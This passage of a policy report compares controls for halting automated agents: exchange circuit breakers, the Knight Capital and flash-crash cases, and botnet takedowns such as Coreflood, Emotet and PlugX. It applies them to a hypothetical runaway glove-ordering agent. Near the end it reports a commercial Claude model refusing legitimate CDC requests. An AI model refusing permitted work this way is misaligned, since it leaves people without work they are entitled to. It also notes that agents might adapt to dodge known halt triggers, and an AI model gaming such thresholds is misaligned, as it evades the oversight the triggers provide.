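Grid frequency is the hardest thing for the marketplace to replace. It has a known normal value, it is almost the same across a connected grid, and a relay can measure it without data from anyone else. A jump in glove orders could come from a road closure, an epidemic or a loop among agents. To tell these apart, the marketplace would have to compare orders with hospitals' glove use, which only the hospitals know. It could require members to report their use, but they might overstate it if a high figure protected their agents from a halt.

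Grid engineers can also publish their thresholds, because a falling frequency doesn't adapt to avoid a relay. Reid and colleagues would keep a platform's thresholds secret because agents might adapt to avoid them. But the generators that disconnected too early in 2003 are a reason not to keep everything secret, since companies cannot coordinate settings they don't know. The marketplace could tell its members the order in which it would slow or suspend different kinds of agent, and keep only the exact trigger levels secret.

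The duty to obey first and argue later would transfer more easily, at least among members who have agreed to it. If the marketplace ordered a two-hour pause, the distributor could refuse only on grounds set out in the terms, such as a delivery that a patient urgently needed. It would have to say so at once, and both sides would keep a record. But a marketplace that earns fees from every trade might be slow to order a pause, so someone independent would need to check how it used the power. A grid coordinator has less of a conflict of interest because it does not take part in the electricity market.

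Members can also prepare to operate while disconnected from the others. New England kept its power in 2003 because it could generate enough of its own when the connections failed. Similarly, a hospital group could lose its buying agent for an afternoon without running short if it had a few days' supply of gloves and staff who could still order by telephone.

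## How do exchanges decide who may stop trading?

On a stock exchange, software from hundreds of competing firms trades the same shares, mostly without a person approving each order. Several parties hold separate powers to stop this software, whereas a grid coordinator can instruct every company in its region.

| Who stops trading | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The trading firm | Its own software and unfilled orders | As long as the firm chooses |
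| Its broker | Orders that break preset limits, before they reach an exchange | As long as orders break the limits |
| The exchange | One member's access and unfilled orders | Until the exchange readmits the member |
| US exchanges together, under price-band rules | Trading in one share | Five minutes or longer |
| US exchanges together, under market-wide rules | Trading in all shares and share options | 15 minutes or the rest of the day |
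| The US regulator | One share, or all trading | Up to 10 business days for one share, 90 days for all trading |

The clearest rules on the first of these powers, and on the exchange's power over a member, are technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. They took effect in January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders on every exchange at once. If a technical fault prevents this, the exchange must be able to cancel them for the firm. The exchange must also be able to suspend a member on its own initiative and delete that member's remaining orders. By contrast, when vendor A suspended the hospital group's account, the queued glove order stayed in the marketplace's system.

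In the United States, most investors reach an exchange only through a broker, which has to check their orders first. Under Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, the broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. It must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker generally has to keep direct control of these checks, so customers can't switch them off. The broker's chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply with the rule.

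Price bands protect a single share from sudden jumps. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes the current system, "limit up-limit down", which the commission approved in 2012. The exchanges calculate a share's average price over the past five minutes and reject trades too far above or below it. For most large companies the band is 5%, so if the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If trading can't return to the band within 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes.

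Market-wide halts begin when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. At 7% and 13%, trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. At 20%, it stops for the day. The SEC can also suspend trading by order, but a suspension of the whole market takes effect only if the president does not disapprove. Every SEC suspension has a maximum length, unlike a halt under H.R. 9917.

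### A firm that did not stop itself

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading. On August 1, 2012, it lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old program that no longer counted how many shares it had bought or sold, so that server kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

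According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one trading group, but none for the router.

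Knight also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old program too.

The Knight case shows why it matters who controls each safeguard. Knight was both the trader and the broker responsible for checking the orders, so its mistakes defeated both safeguards. An exchange could not have helped much by deleting unfilled orders, because Knight's orders were filled so quickly. It would have had to cut off Knight's access, which would also have stopped legitimate orders from Knight's customers.

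SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers. That kind of warning is weaker if an agent's mistakes mostly cost other people money. Knight's trades did affect others: in 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

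### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

The glove orders resemble the "flash crash" of 2010 more closely, because several firms' programs made the problem worse by reacting to one another. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

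MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the final report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In one 14-second stretch, high-speed traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The futures price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange CME automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Its system does this when the next trade would set off a chain of stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level) and push the price beyond a set range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. CME Group (2010) says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders.

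The exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also thought the pause had worked. The program that started the selling sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 or so afterwards, while prices were recovering. The pause therefore helped by giving buyers time to return, and nobody had to identify the seller or make it stop. A regulatory advisory committee agreed that five seconds had been enough that day, but warned that such a short pause might fail after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

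Share trading went less smoothly. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to pause when prices moved too far, and many of those systems paused at about the same time. Each pause protected the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers for some shares, much as generators that disconnected to avoid damage had deepened the 2003 blackout. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

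The exchanges also had different rules for shares whose prices were moving fast. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in them, while other exchanges kept trading them at full speed. Some people argued that this sent sell orders to places with fewer buyers. Others argued that the slowdown gave buyers in New York time to respond. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports both views without choosing between them.

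Exchanges normally have to pass on an order if another exchange offers a better price, but they may declare "self-help" and stop sending orders to an exchange that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Two exchanges did this to NYSE Arca, the main market for exchange-traded funds, minutes before the worst of the crash. This protected them from Arca's delays, but may also have cut sellers off from some of the remaining buyers.

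### Cancelling trades that should not have happened

Unlike most parties that halt agents, an exchange can also undo some of what happened before the halt. Exchanges have "clearly erroneous" rules that let them cancel a trade if its price is too far from a reference price. On the evening of May 6, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade from the crash that was at least 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m. This covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds.

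Nobody knew the 60% figure in advance, which made the crash harder to manage. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $3, a few minutes after they were worth $10, and then sells them at $9. If the exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, the firm owes 1,000 shares it doesn't have. Buying them at $10 turns a $6,000 profit into a $1,000 loss. Traders told the regulators that worries like this had influenced whether they kept trading, so the uncertainty gave buyers another reason to leave.

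In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective standards for cancelling trades. CME had asked for uniform standards set in advance. But Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan Erroneous Revamp* (2016) reports that the three largest American exchange operators were still planning to harmonise their rules six years later.

### When single-share pauses multiply

The price bands introduced after the flash crash had their hardest test on August 24, 2015. The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media quotes an executive at the exchange operator Bats who put it at 1,529.

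Exchange-traded funds were hit especially hard. Such a fund holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share, so traders judge its value by the prices of what it holds. That morning, safeguards delayed the opening of nearly half of the funds' underlying shares on the New York exchange. Traders had to value the funds without many of those prices, and the funds fell sharply and hit their own bands. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 funds had a trading pause. The delays in New York can't be the full explanation, since a fund that tracked Nasdaq's largest companies was also extremely volatile.

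Each pause followed its rule, but nobody had made sure that a fund and the shares it held would stop and restart together. The exchanges responded by planning fewer pauses and a common way to reopen. Under a change the SEC approved (Federal Register, 2017), a paused share stays paused until the exchange where it is listed reopens it. Other exchanges can no longer restart trading on their own after a set time.

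### Market-wide halts in China and the United States

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts after share prices fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. A presidential task force argued that the alternative to planned halts was "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Under the early rules, trading halted when the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. By October 1997 the market had risen so much that a 350-point fall, enough to trigger a half-hour halt, was only 4.5%. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the index fell another 200 points, which was enough to close the market for the day. The SEC's staff concluded that the thresholds were too low. Many people also thought that they were too close together and may have encouraged selling.

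China made a similar mistake in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. The market reached both thresholds on January 4, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on January 7, when trading resumed at 9:57 a.m. after the first halt and ended for the day three minutes later. The authorities suspended the rule from January 8. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts did not stabilise the market and that they made prices slower to reflect what investors knew.

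The wider American thresholds caused less trouble in March 2020, when fears about COVID-19 led to four halts:

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On each day, the New York exchange set up a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7%. Computers carried out the halt itself. A central data service, which checks the index every second, announced the breach. The exchange that listed each share then sent a halt message for it, and the options exchanges stopped trading when those messages arrived. The halt covered more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 kinds of option.

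CME did not subscribe to the data service. Its staff heard about each halt on the call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. By then, about 4,400 contracts had traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began, but CME cancelled none. Whether a trade made a few seconds too late was cancelled could therefore depend on the exchange.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All the shares in the index reopened within 15 minutes of each halt ending, and rapid price swings subsided. But the group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, advised by large trading firms. It also could not observe how the same days would have gone without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* estimates the effect of the halts using a comparison group.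 It found that prices swung more just after reopening, but that traders also bought more of the shares that had fallen most, and that on balance the halts stabilised the market.

### The magnet effect

When a price nears the threshold for a halt, investors who fear being unable to sell can rush to do so early and push the price to the threshold. This is called the "magnet effect". Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports this criticism. It also cites a source at a European exchange who thought pauses in single shares had worked well but market-wide halts could add to uncertainty.

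A rule that halts trading when prices fall can make a halt more likely even if investors don't panic. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree about a share's prospects and the optimists borrow money to buy more of it. They could not sell during a halt, so a further fall in the share's value might leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to sell before trading stops to pay off their loans. As the price gets closer to the threshold, it swings more and a halt becomes more likely. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers compared this market with an identical one that had no halt rule and found that the rule generally lowered the share's price.

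A simpler calculation shows why the distance between thresholds matters. If a price moves at random with no trend, the chance that it falls by at least *d* before the market closes is 2Φ(−*d*/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the price change over that time and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Distance to the next threshold | Chance if σ is 2 points | Chance if σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
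| 2 points (China, from 5% to 7%) | 32% | 50% |
| 6 points (United States, from 7% to 13%) | 0.3% | 5% |

The magnet effect makes volatility (σ) rise as the distance to the next halt threshold (*d*) shrinks. With China's thresholds, even modest extra selling after the first halt made a second halt about as likely as not.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares nearing their daily price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of the threshold for a market-wide halt. But the study covered only a small group of shares, and a ceiling attracts buyers, so these results are weak evidence that halts cause panic selling.

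Defenders of halts point to March 2020. The working group noted that prices kept falling after all four halts, with no decline reaching 13%, and that on March 11 the index fell 6.07% without reaching 7%. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, also found less trading and more stability around most such events.

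This is good evidence against the claim that halts always attract prices, but not against the narrower claim about badly spaced thresholds. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left traders little time to rush. The pandemic was also a real cause of the losses, so prices would have fallen even without the rule. Basing the trigger on how violently a price is moving, instead of how far it has fallen, might improve the rule. This weakened the magnet effect in the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

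### The glove orders under exchange rules

The marketplace could adapt all six kinds of control. The buying agent placed its first extra order, for 300 cases, when the quote was six days, and its second when the quote was nine days.

| Control | Version for gloves | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own limit | The hospital group caps its stock at 600 cases | Blocked the second extra order |
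| The broker's check | The firm that connects the agent to the marketplace holds repeated orders | Probably caught the second extra order |
| The exchange's power over a member | The marketplace suspends the buying agent and deletes its queued orders | Stopped that agent but left the other two running |
| A single-share pause | Glove trading pauses when the quote reaches nine days | Stopped all three agents before the second extra order |
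| A market-wide halt | Trade in all medical supplies pauses | Stopped the glove orders and every unrelated purchase |
| The regulator's suspension | A health ministry suspends automated glove trading for up to ten days | Nothing, unless a law gave the ministry this power |

The simplest control is the hospital group's own cap, but it works only if somebody has set it and connected it to the ordering tool. Knight had a $2 million limit but failed to connect it. The pause in glove trading doesn't depend on members preparing in advance, and it works without anyone deciding which agent is at fault. As the flash crash showed, such a pause may be enough when programs are mostly reacting to one another.

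Choosing the trigger is harder. With a six-day wait, the hospitals needed 600 cases, so the first extra order was sensible, and a pause at that point would have interrupted trade over an ordinary road closure. A pause at nine days would have come just in time, but in an epidemic the same trigger would hold up gloves that hospitals needed. Since a halt cannot produce more gloves, trade should resume if members' figures on glove use show during the pause that the demand is real.

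The marketplace also has no broad index like the S&P 500. The working group preferred an index to a single product because a brief imbalance in one product could trigger a halt by mistake. Gloves may have only a handful of suppliers, so one strange quote could cause a mistaken halt. An average across suppliers would be safer, though one large distributor could still move it.

Members' agents would soon learn about a nine-day trigger and might order heavily at eight days. They would have less reason to rush if the pause lasted only two hours and hospitals kept a few days' supply. A halt of several days would give even a cautious buyer good reason to order early.

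Agents could also move their orders to a competing marketplace. American exchanges prevent this by halting a share everywhere at once and letting the exchange that lists it reopen it. Gloves have no listing exchange, so rival marketplaces would have to agree on whose pause they would all follow. Otherwise, a pause on one could send all the orders to another with fewer sellers, as some people suspected the New York exchange's slowdown had done in 2010.

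Mistaken share trades are also easier to reverse than mistaken orders for goods. A share trade in the United States settles after one business day, and cancelling it before then mostly means correcting accounts. Once a factory has made 300 extra cases of gloves and a truck has delivered them, someone has to pay for the gloves and the delivery. The marketplace could treat large automated orders as provisional for an hour, except those for urgent medical needs, and publish the rules for cancelling them. Distributors would know not to start production during that hour.

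All these controls depend on every order arriving through a known member. An exchange may not know the investor behind an order, but it knows which broker sent it and can disconnect that broker. Hugging Face had no such firm to turn to in July.

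## How are botnets stopped when their owners will not act?

A marketplace can disconnect its members because it knows who they are, but police and security firms often have to stop software whose operator is in hiding. The usual case is a botnet, a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software (malware) and controls remotely. The infected machines regularly contact a command-and-control server for instructions, usually without their owners noticing. The controller can use them to steal passwords, send spam or flood a website with traffic until it fails.

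An agent can be just as hard to stop if its deployer is absent, unknown or hostile. Suppose the freight firm on the glove marketplace goes bankrupt and its staff leave. The firm has already paid its cloud host to the end of the year, so its logistics agent keeps reserving trucks that nobody will load. Truck owners who call the firm get no answer. The deployer may be unknown, as it was for days after the attack on Hugging Face. A criminal who used an agent to break into hospitals' accounts would ignore a request to stop.

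### Why nobody may simply clean up another person's computer

A truck owner with some technical skill might break into the freight firm's server and shut the agent down. In the United States this would probably be a crime. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, part of a 2024 request for a warrant against malware called PlugX, quotes the law against knowingly sending a program or command to a computer and so intentionally damaging it without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment of data, a program or a system, so even deleting malware could qualify.

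German law creates a similar risk. *Maßnahmen aktiver Cyberabwehr* (Boll, Gärtner and colleagues, 2024), a study of active cyber defence, points out that security researchers often have to use the same techniques as criminals. They may therefore face prosecution despite their good intentions.

The ban protects owners from outsiders who make mistakes while trying to help. A stranger can't tell what else a computer is doing, and any intruder could claim to have been removing malware. A company may defend its own systems, as Hugging Face did, but it generally needs the owner's consent or legal authority to change someone else's.

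For American police, that authority is usually a warrant. A single federal judge can authorise remote searches of computers across the country if someone has damaged them without authorisation and they are in at least five judicial districts. Other methods have a different legal basis:

| Method and case | Legal basis | Notice to computer owners or users | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting domains: No-IP, 2014 | Restraining order in a civil lawsuit | None beforehand | A federal court, which first heard only Microsoft |
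| Stop command: Coreflood, 2011 | Warrants and a civil restraining order | Through internet providers and the FBI | A federal court, which had to renew the order |
| Removal by update: Emotet, 2021 | The laws of each country involved | Partly through a Dutch police website | Courts and prosecutors in several countries |
| Removal by command: PlugX, 2024–25 | Search and seizure warrants | Through internet providers, after a delay | A federal judge, for 14 days at a time |
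| Isolation: Mirai, 2017–18 | Normally the customer's contract | At once, on screen and by email | The internet provider's own staff |

### Seizing servers and domains

The most direct way to disable a botnet is to cut the infected computers off from their controller. Police can seize the command-and-control server or redirect the domain name that leads to it. In March 2026, American investigators working with Canada and Germany used warrants to seize domains and virtual servers behind four botnets. The botnets had taken over more than three million devices such as routers and web cameras, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). A seizure like this requires nothing of the devices' owners, but it leaves the malware in place, so a controller who regains contact can use the devices again.

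Microsoft used the same method in June 2014 and disrupted far more than it intended. No-IP, a service run by Vitalwerks, gives fixed names to home computers and cameras whose internet addresses change. Criminals used it too. Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that about 18,000 No-IP names served two families of malware, which it had detected 7.4 million times in a year. The court gave Microsoft control of more than twenty No-IP domains. Microsoft planned to block the malicious names and let all other traffic through.

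No-IP said that Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic and that about four million names stopped working. Microsoft said that a technical error had temporarily cut off service for some customers, and announced the next morning that it had restored everything. No-IP disputed this. If Microsoft's count of malicious names and No-IP's count of failed names are both right, fewer than one in 200 of the disrupted names was malicious.

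The companies also disagreed about whether the seizure was necessary. Microsoft argued No-IP had done too little about abuse, while No-IP said it would have blocked the names immediately if Microsoft had asked. In a July settlement, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals and expressed regret for the outages. Secrecy made sense against the malware's authors, who could have moved to other domains, but the court had less reason to act without hearing from No-IP, a known company that could block individual names.

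Volunteers countered the Conficker worm without a court order. The worm infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008. Each day it calculated a list of domain names where it might find instructions. The list had 250 names at first and 50,000 in a later version, and the controllers needed to register only one. Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which tried to register or block every name before the controllers could use it.

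This largely kept the controllers from using those domains. But the group had to persuade each of the more than a hundred national and other registries responsible for the names, because it could compel none of them. It also couldn't make anyone clean a computer, and in 2015 Hadi Asghari and colleagues still counted nearly a million infected machines. A registry loses little by blocking an unused name, so voluntary cooperation was easier to get than it would be on the glove marketplace, where a distributor that pauses its agent may lose sales to one that doesn't.

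Blocking domains is also less effective if infected machines pass commands directly to one another. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes the long survival of the botnet Sality to this peer-to-peer design. When authorities disrupted Sality in 2026, they had to target both the peer-to-peer network and the domains that supported it. They could then begin the longer job of finding and cleaning the infected computers, according to CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades*.

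### Sending a stop command

Coreflood recorded keystrokes to steal bank logins, and it kept collecting data even when its servers did not respond, so cutting the connection would not have been enough. In April 2011 the US government therefore seized five servers and 29 domains and put its own servers in their place. When an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, the government's server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the servers had to keep sending the command.

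The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* lists further limits on the operation. Officials would not look at information stored on the computers, and owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. The FBI planned to delete the malware only for owners who gave written consent, which the stop command did not require.

The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that daily signals from infected computers fell by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad within about ten days. Computers abroad did not receive the stop command, so the command probably explains only part of the decline. The government also credited the decline to Coreflood no longer being able to update itself to evade antivirus software, and to many victims having learned that they were infected.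 Signals are an imperfect measure, because a computer sends more of them if it restarts often.

The temporary stop still gave victims time to make repairs. One hospital network found about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers infected and could investigate them without also rushing to prevent further theft. The court then let the government keep sending the stop command under a preliminary injunction, according to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*.

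### Removing malware remotely

Ten years later, police removed the Emotet malware without asking each infected computer's owner. Emotet spread by email and installed other criminals' malware for a fee. In January 2021, police from several countries took over its servers and replaced its next update with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the file automatically, and it cut their link to Emotet's controllers. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says investigators had identified about 1.6 million apparently infected computers. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

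German police had delivered a module through the same servers, and on April 25 it uninstalled Emotet itself, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021). American officials noted that foreign police, not FBI agents, had replaced the file. BornCity's *Details of Emotet uninstallation by law enforcement officials* reports that people in Germany debated whether the removal was permissible.

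The American operation against PlugX had a clearer legal basis. Hackers working for the Chinese government used PlugX to steal files, and one version received commands from a single internet address. French police gained access to the server at that address. PlugX also had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to confirm that it did not affect legitimate files. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI obtained nine successive warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department.

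Each of these warrants lasted 14 days, so the FBI had to keep going back to a judge to justify continuing. The judge also allowed the FBI to delay telling owners, because publicity could have prompted the hackers to change the malware before the FBI had finished.

In April 2026 the FBI went further and changed settings on routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over. Its commands restored the routers' normal connections and closed the hackers' way in. The Justice Department says owners can undo the changes at any time by resetting their routers. This is a useful safeguard when officials act without the owner's consent, though a reset may also reopen the vulnerability.

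Germany may give its police broader powers. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), a bill that the German government sent to parliament in June, would let federal police do three things to a system that is the source of a cyberattack:

- forbid its operation;
- redirect or block its traffic;
- read, delete or change data connected with the attack, without the owner's knowledge if necessary.

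Under the bill, police would generally need a court order to intrude on a private system without consent if doing so lets them collect data. In an emergency they could act first, but their order would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. They would have to reverse their changes afterwards where possible. The bill would allow measures that unavoidably affect third parties.

### Isolating infected customers

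An internet provider can stop an infected device without touching it by moving the customer's connection into a "walled garden", which blocks most of the internet and shows a page explaining the problem. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a European provider that had several million customers. The infected devices carried Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar equipment.

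The researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to isolation, an email or no notice, and then checked for further signs of infection.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation, with an email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Emailing owners made no measurable difference to the cleanup rate. Isolation raised it, but the groups were so small that the true advantage over no notice could plausibly be between about 3 and 33 percentage points. The high cleanup rate without notice is probably due largely to Mirai, which disappears when the owner restarts the device. Malware that survives a restart would be a harder test.

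A restarted device remains vulnerable, and in the researchers' laboratory Mirai reinfected some devices within minutes. Yet only 5% of 97 customers whom the provider had isolated earlier showed signs of Mirai again over the next five months. The researchers could not fully explain this low rate. Many customers had misunderstood the problem and run antivirus software on their computers, although the infection was in another device.

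Isolation was also fairly mild. Customers could still reach 41 approved sites, including webmail and online banking. They could release themselves by filling in a form describing what they had done, but lost this option after two further isolations within 30 days. Anyone who did nothing was reconnected after 30 days. Some customers need more than one round of isolation. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018) covers 1,736 isolations of 1,208 customers, an average of about 1.4 each.

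Internet providers have little reason to notify or isolate infected customers. They can match an internet address to a customer, but they pay for the support calls, while the malware mostly harms other people. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012) cites a survey in which Dutch providers notified or isolated only about 10% of infected customers, although they claimed to notify every customer they knew to be infected.

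### How soon botnets return

Emotet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after police took its servers and less than seven months after they uninstalled it. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) explains that another botnet, TrickBot, installed Emotet on computers it already controlled.

TrickBot had itself survived a takedown. In October 2020 a group of companies disabled 94% of its core servers, but by May 2021 it was the most common malware family in the security firm Check Point's rankings (Ladutska, Trafimchuk et al.). Its operators had kept enough equipment and skill to rebuild.

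When authorities disrupt one botnet, a rival sometimes grows in its place. After they disrupted RapperBot in August 2025, another botnet, Aisuru, grew from about 50,000 active machines a day to 200,000 within weeks, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. Aisuru was one of the four botnets that authorities disrupted in March 2026.

Repeated takedowns may discourage criminals even when the sites return. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examined police action against websites that flood other sites with traffic for a fee. After a second wave of seizures, all the seized sites quickly reappeared and the number of attacks barely changed. But the study found that over five years people in this trade had come to see it as riskier, and the sites had lost popularity. Police continue to use the method. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*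 (Phillips, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the US government removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized related domains. The malware had been linked to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims.

### Agents with no deployer to call

The owner of an infected computer is innocent and has no use for the malware, so a judge can let police delete it without worrying much about what the owner will lose. But most AI agents are wanted by someone. Hardly anyone would have opted out of having Coreflood stopped, whereas a hospital group might well object to losing the agent that orders its gloves. Deleting an agent could also destroy work that its deployer needs. Isolation suits agents better because it can be reversed.

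No provider can cut off the freight firm's open-weight model, but the firm's cloud host is in a stronger position than police facing a botnet. It controls the servers and has a contract with the firm, so it doesn't have to break into a stranger's computer. If its terms allow, the host can block the agent's outgoing connections, preserve its files and give the firm a way to respond, much as in a walled garden.

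The effect of suspending an agent depends on its deployer. If the freight firm is bankrupt, one suspension will probably end the problem, because nobody is left to restart the agent. If the deployer is unknown, losing the service may prompt it to contact the host, just as internet customers seek help when they are isolated. A hostile deployer can move the agent to another host within hours, so taking away something the deployer can't easily replace, such as a verified marketplace account or a way to receive payments, may be more useful.

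Cloud hosts, like internet providers, have little incentive to act, because the agent's deployer pays them and the truck owners who lose business do not. A host may be unable to tell a runaway booking agent from a busy one by server traffic alone, so it needs evidence from the marketplace or the truck owners. It also needs to know which server to isolate. Suspending the freight firm's entire account could cause a smaller version of the No-IP outage by shutting down the records that a bankruptcy administrator needs to pay the firm's staff.

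Police could not simply reuse the PlugX method, because agents do not share a built-in delete command. Some agents obey any stranger who uses their owner's name, but sending one a false instruction to shut down could itself break computer-misuse law, even if the agent obeyed. The American rule behind the PlugX warrants covers computers that someone has damaged without authorisation, which doesn't describe a server running its own customer's agent. Another part of the rule, for computers whose location someone has concealed, might apply if the deployer hid the server. Otherwise police would probably have to seek an order against the host. If an agent broke into other people's computers and installed copies of itself there, those machines would fit the botnet rules much more closely.

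The German bill would let police forbid the operation of a server from which an agent was attacking other computers, and order network and digital service providers to block its traffic. It would not help with the abandoned logistics agent, because reserving too many trucks is not a cyberattack. For cases that existing law does not cover, Perez proposes an emergency power to order halts at the infrastructure layer, which includes cloud hosts. Given the No-IP case, a court asked for such an order should hear from the host first whenever there is time, and find out whether it can stop one agent without disconnecting others.

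## Should the provider, the deployer or the platform act first?

Most agents that cause trouble have a deployer and a provider that can be reached, and a platform with a list of members. Several companies can then stop the agent, but each may wait for another to do it. A rule about who acts first would require one of them to act without waiting, and the others would keep the power to stop the agent themselves.

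### What only the provider can see

Suppose a thief opens 200 accounts with vendor A and uses its model to run agents that test stolen purchasing cards. The agents place one or two small orders a day on each of several dozen marketplaces, too few for any marketplace to worry about. The thief is the deployer, so won't stop them. Only vendor A receives the requests from all 200 accounts, and it can close the accounts in one step.

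Faults in a model are similar. If a new version starts to repeat an order whenever a web page loads slowly, hundreds of customers' agents may do so on the same day. Each customer can stop only its own agent, but vendor A can move everyone back to the previous version.

Some providers already have monitoring that could support this role. The commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity the company considers harmful, and sometimes intervene, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

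However, a provider often can't tell what a task is for. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. A question that looks dangerous when a stranger asks it may be routine at the agency. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, but the refusals had already interrupted legitimate work. Similarly, Vendor A can read an order for 300 cases of gloves, but it doesn't know how many gloves the hospitals use or how many are in the warehouse.

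A provider's halt can also reach far beyond the problem, as Anthropic's customers found when it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone in June.

### The Pentagon's fear of a vendor's switch

A customer with critical work may not want its vendor to be able to stop that work. The Pentagon gave this as one of its reasons for designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026, which excluded the company from certain military contracts. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

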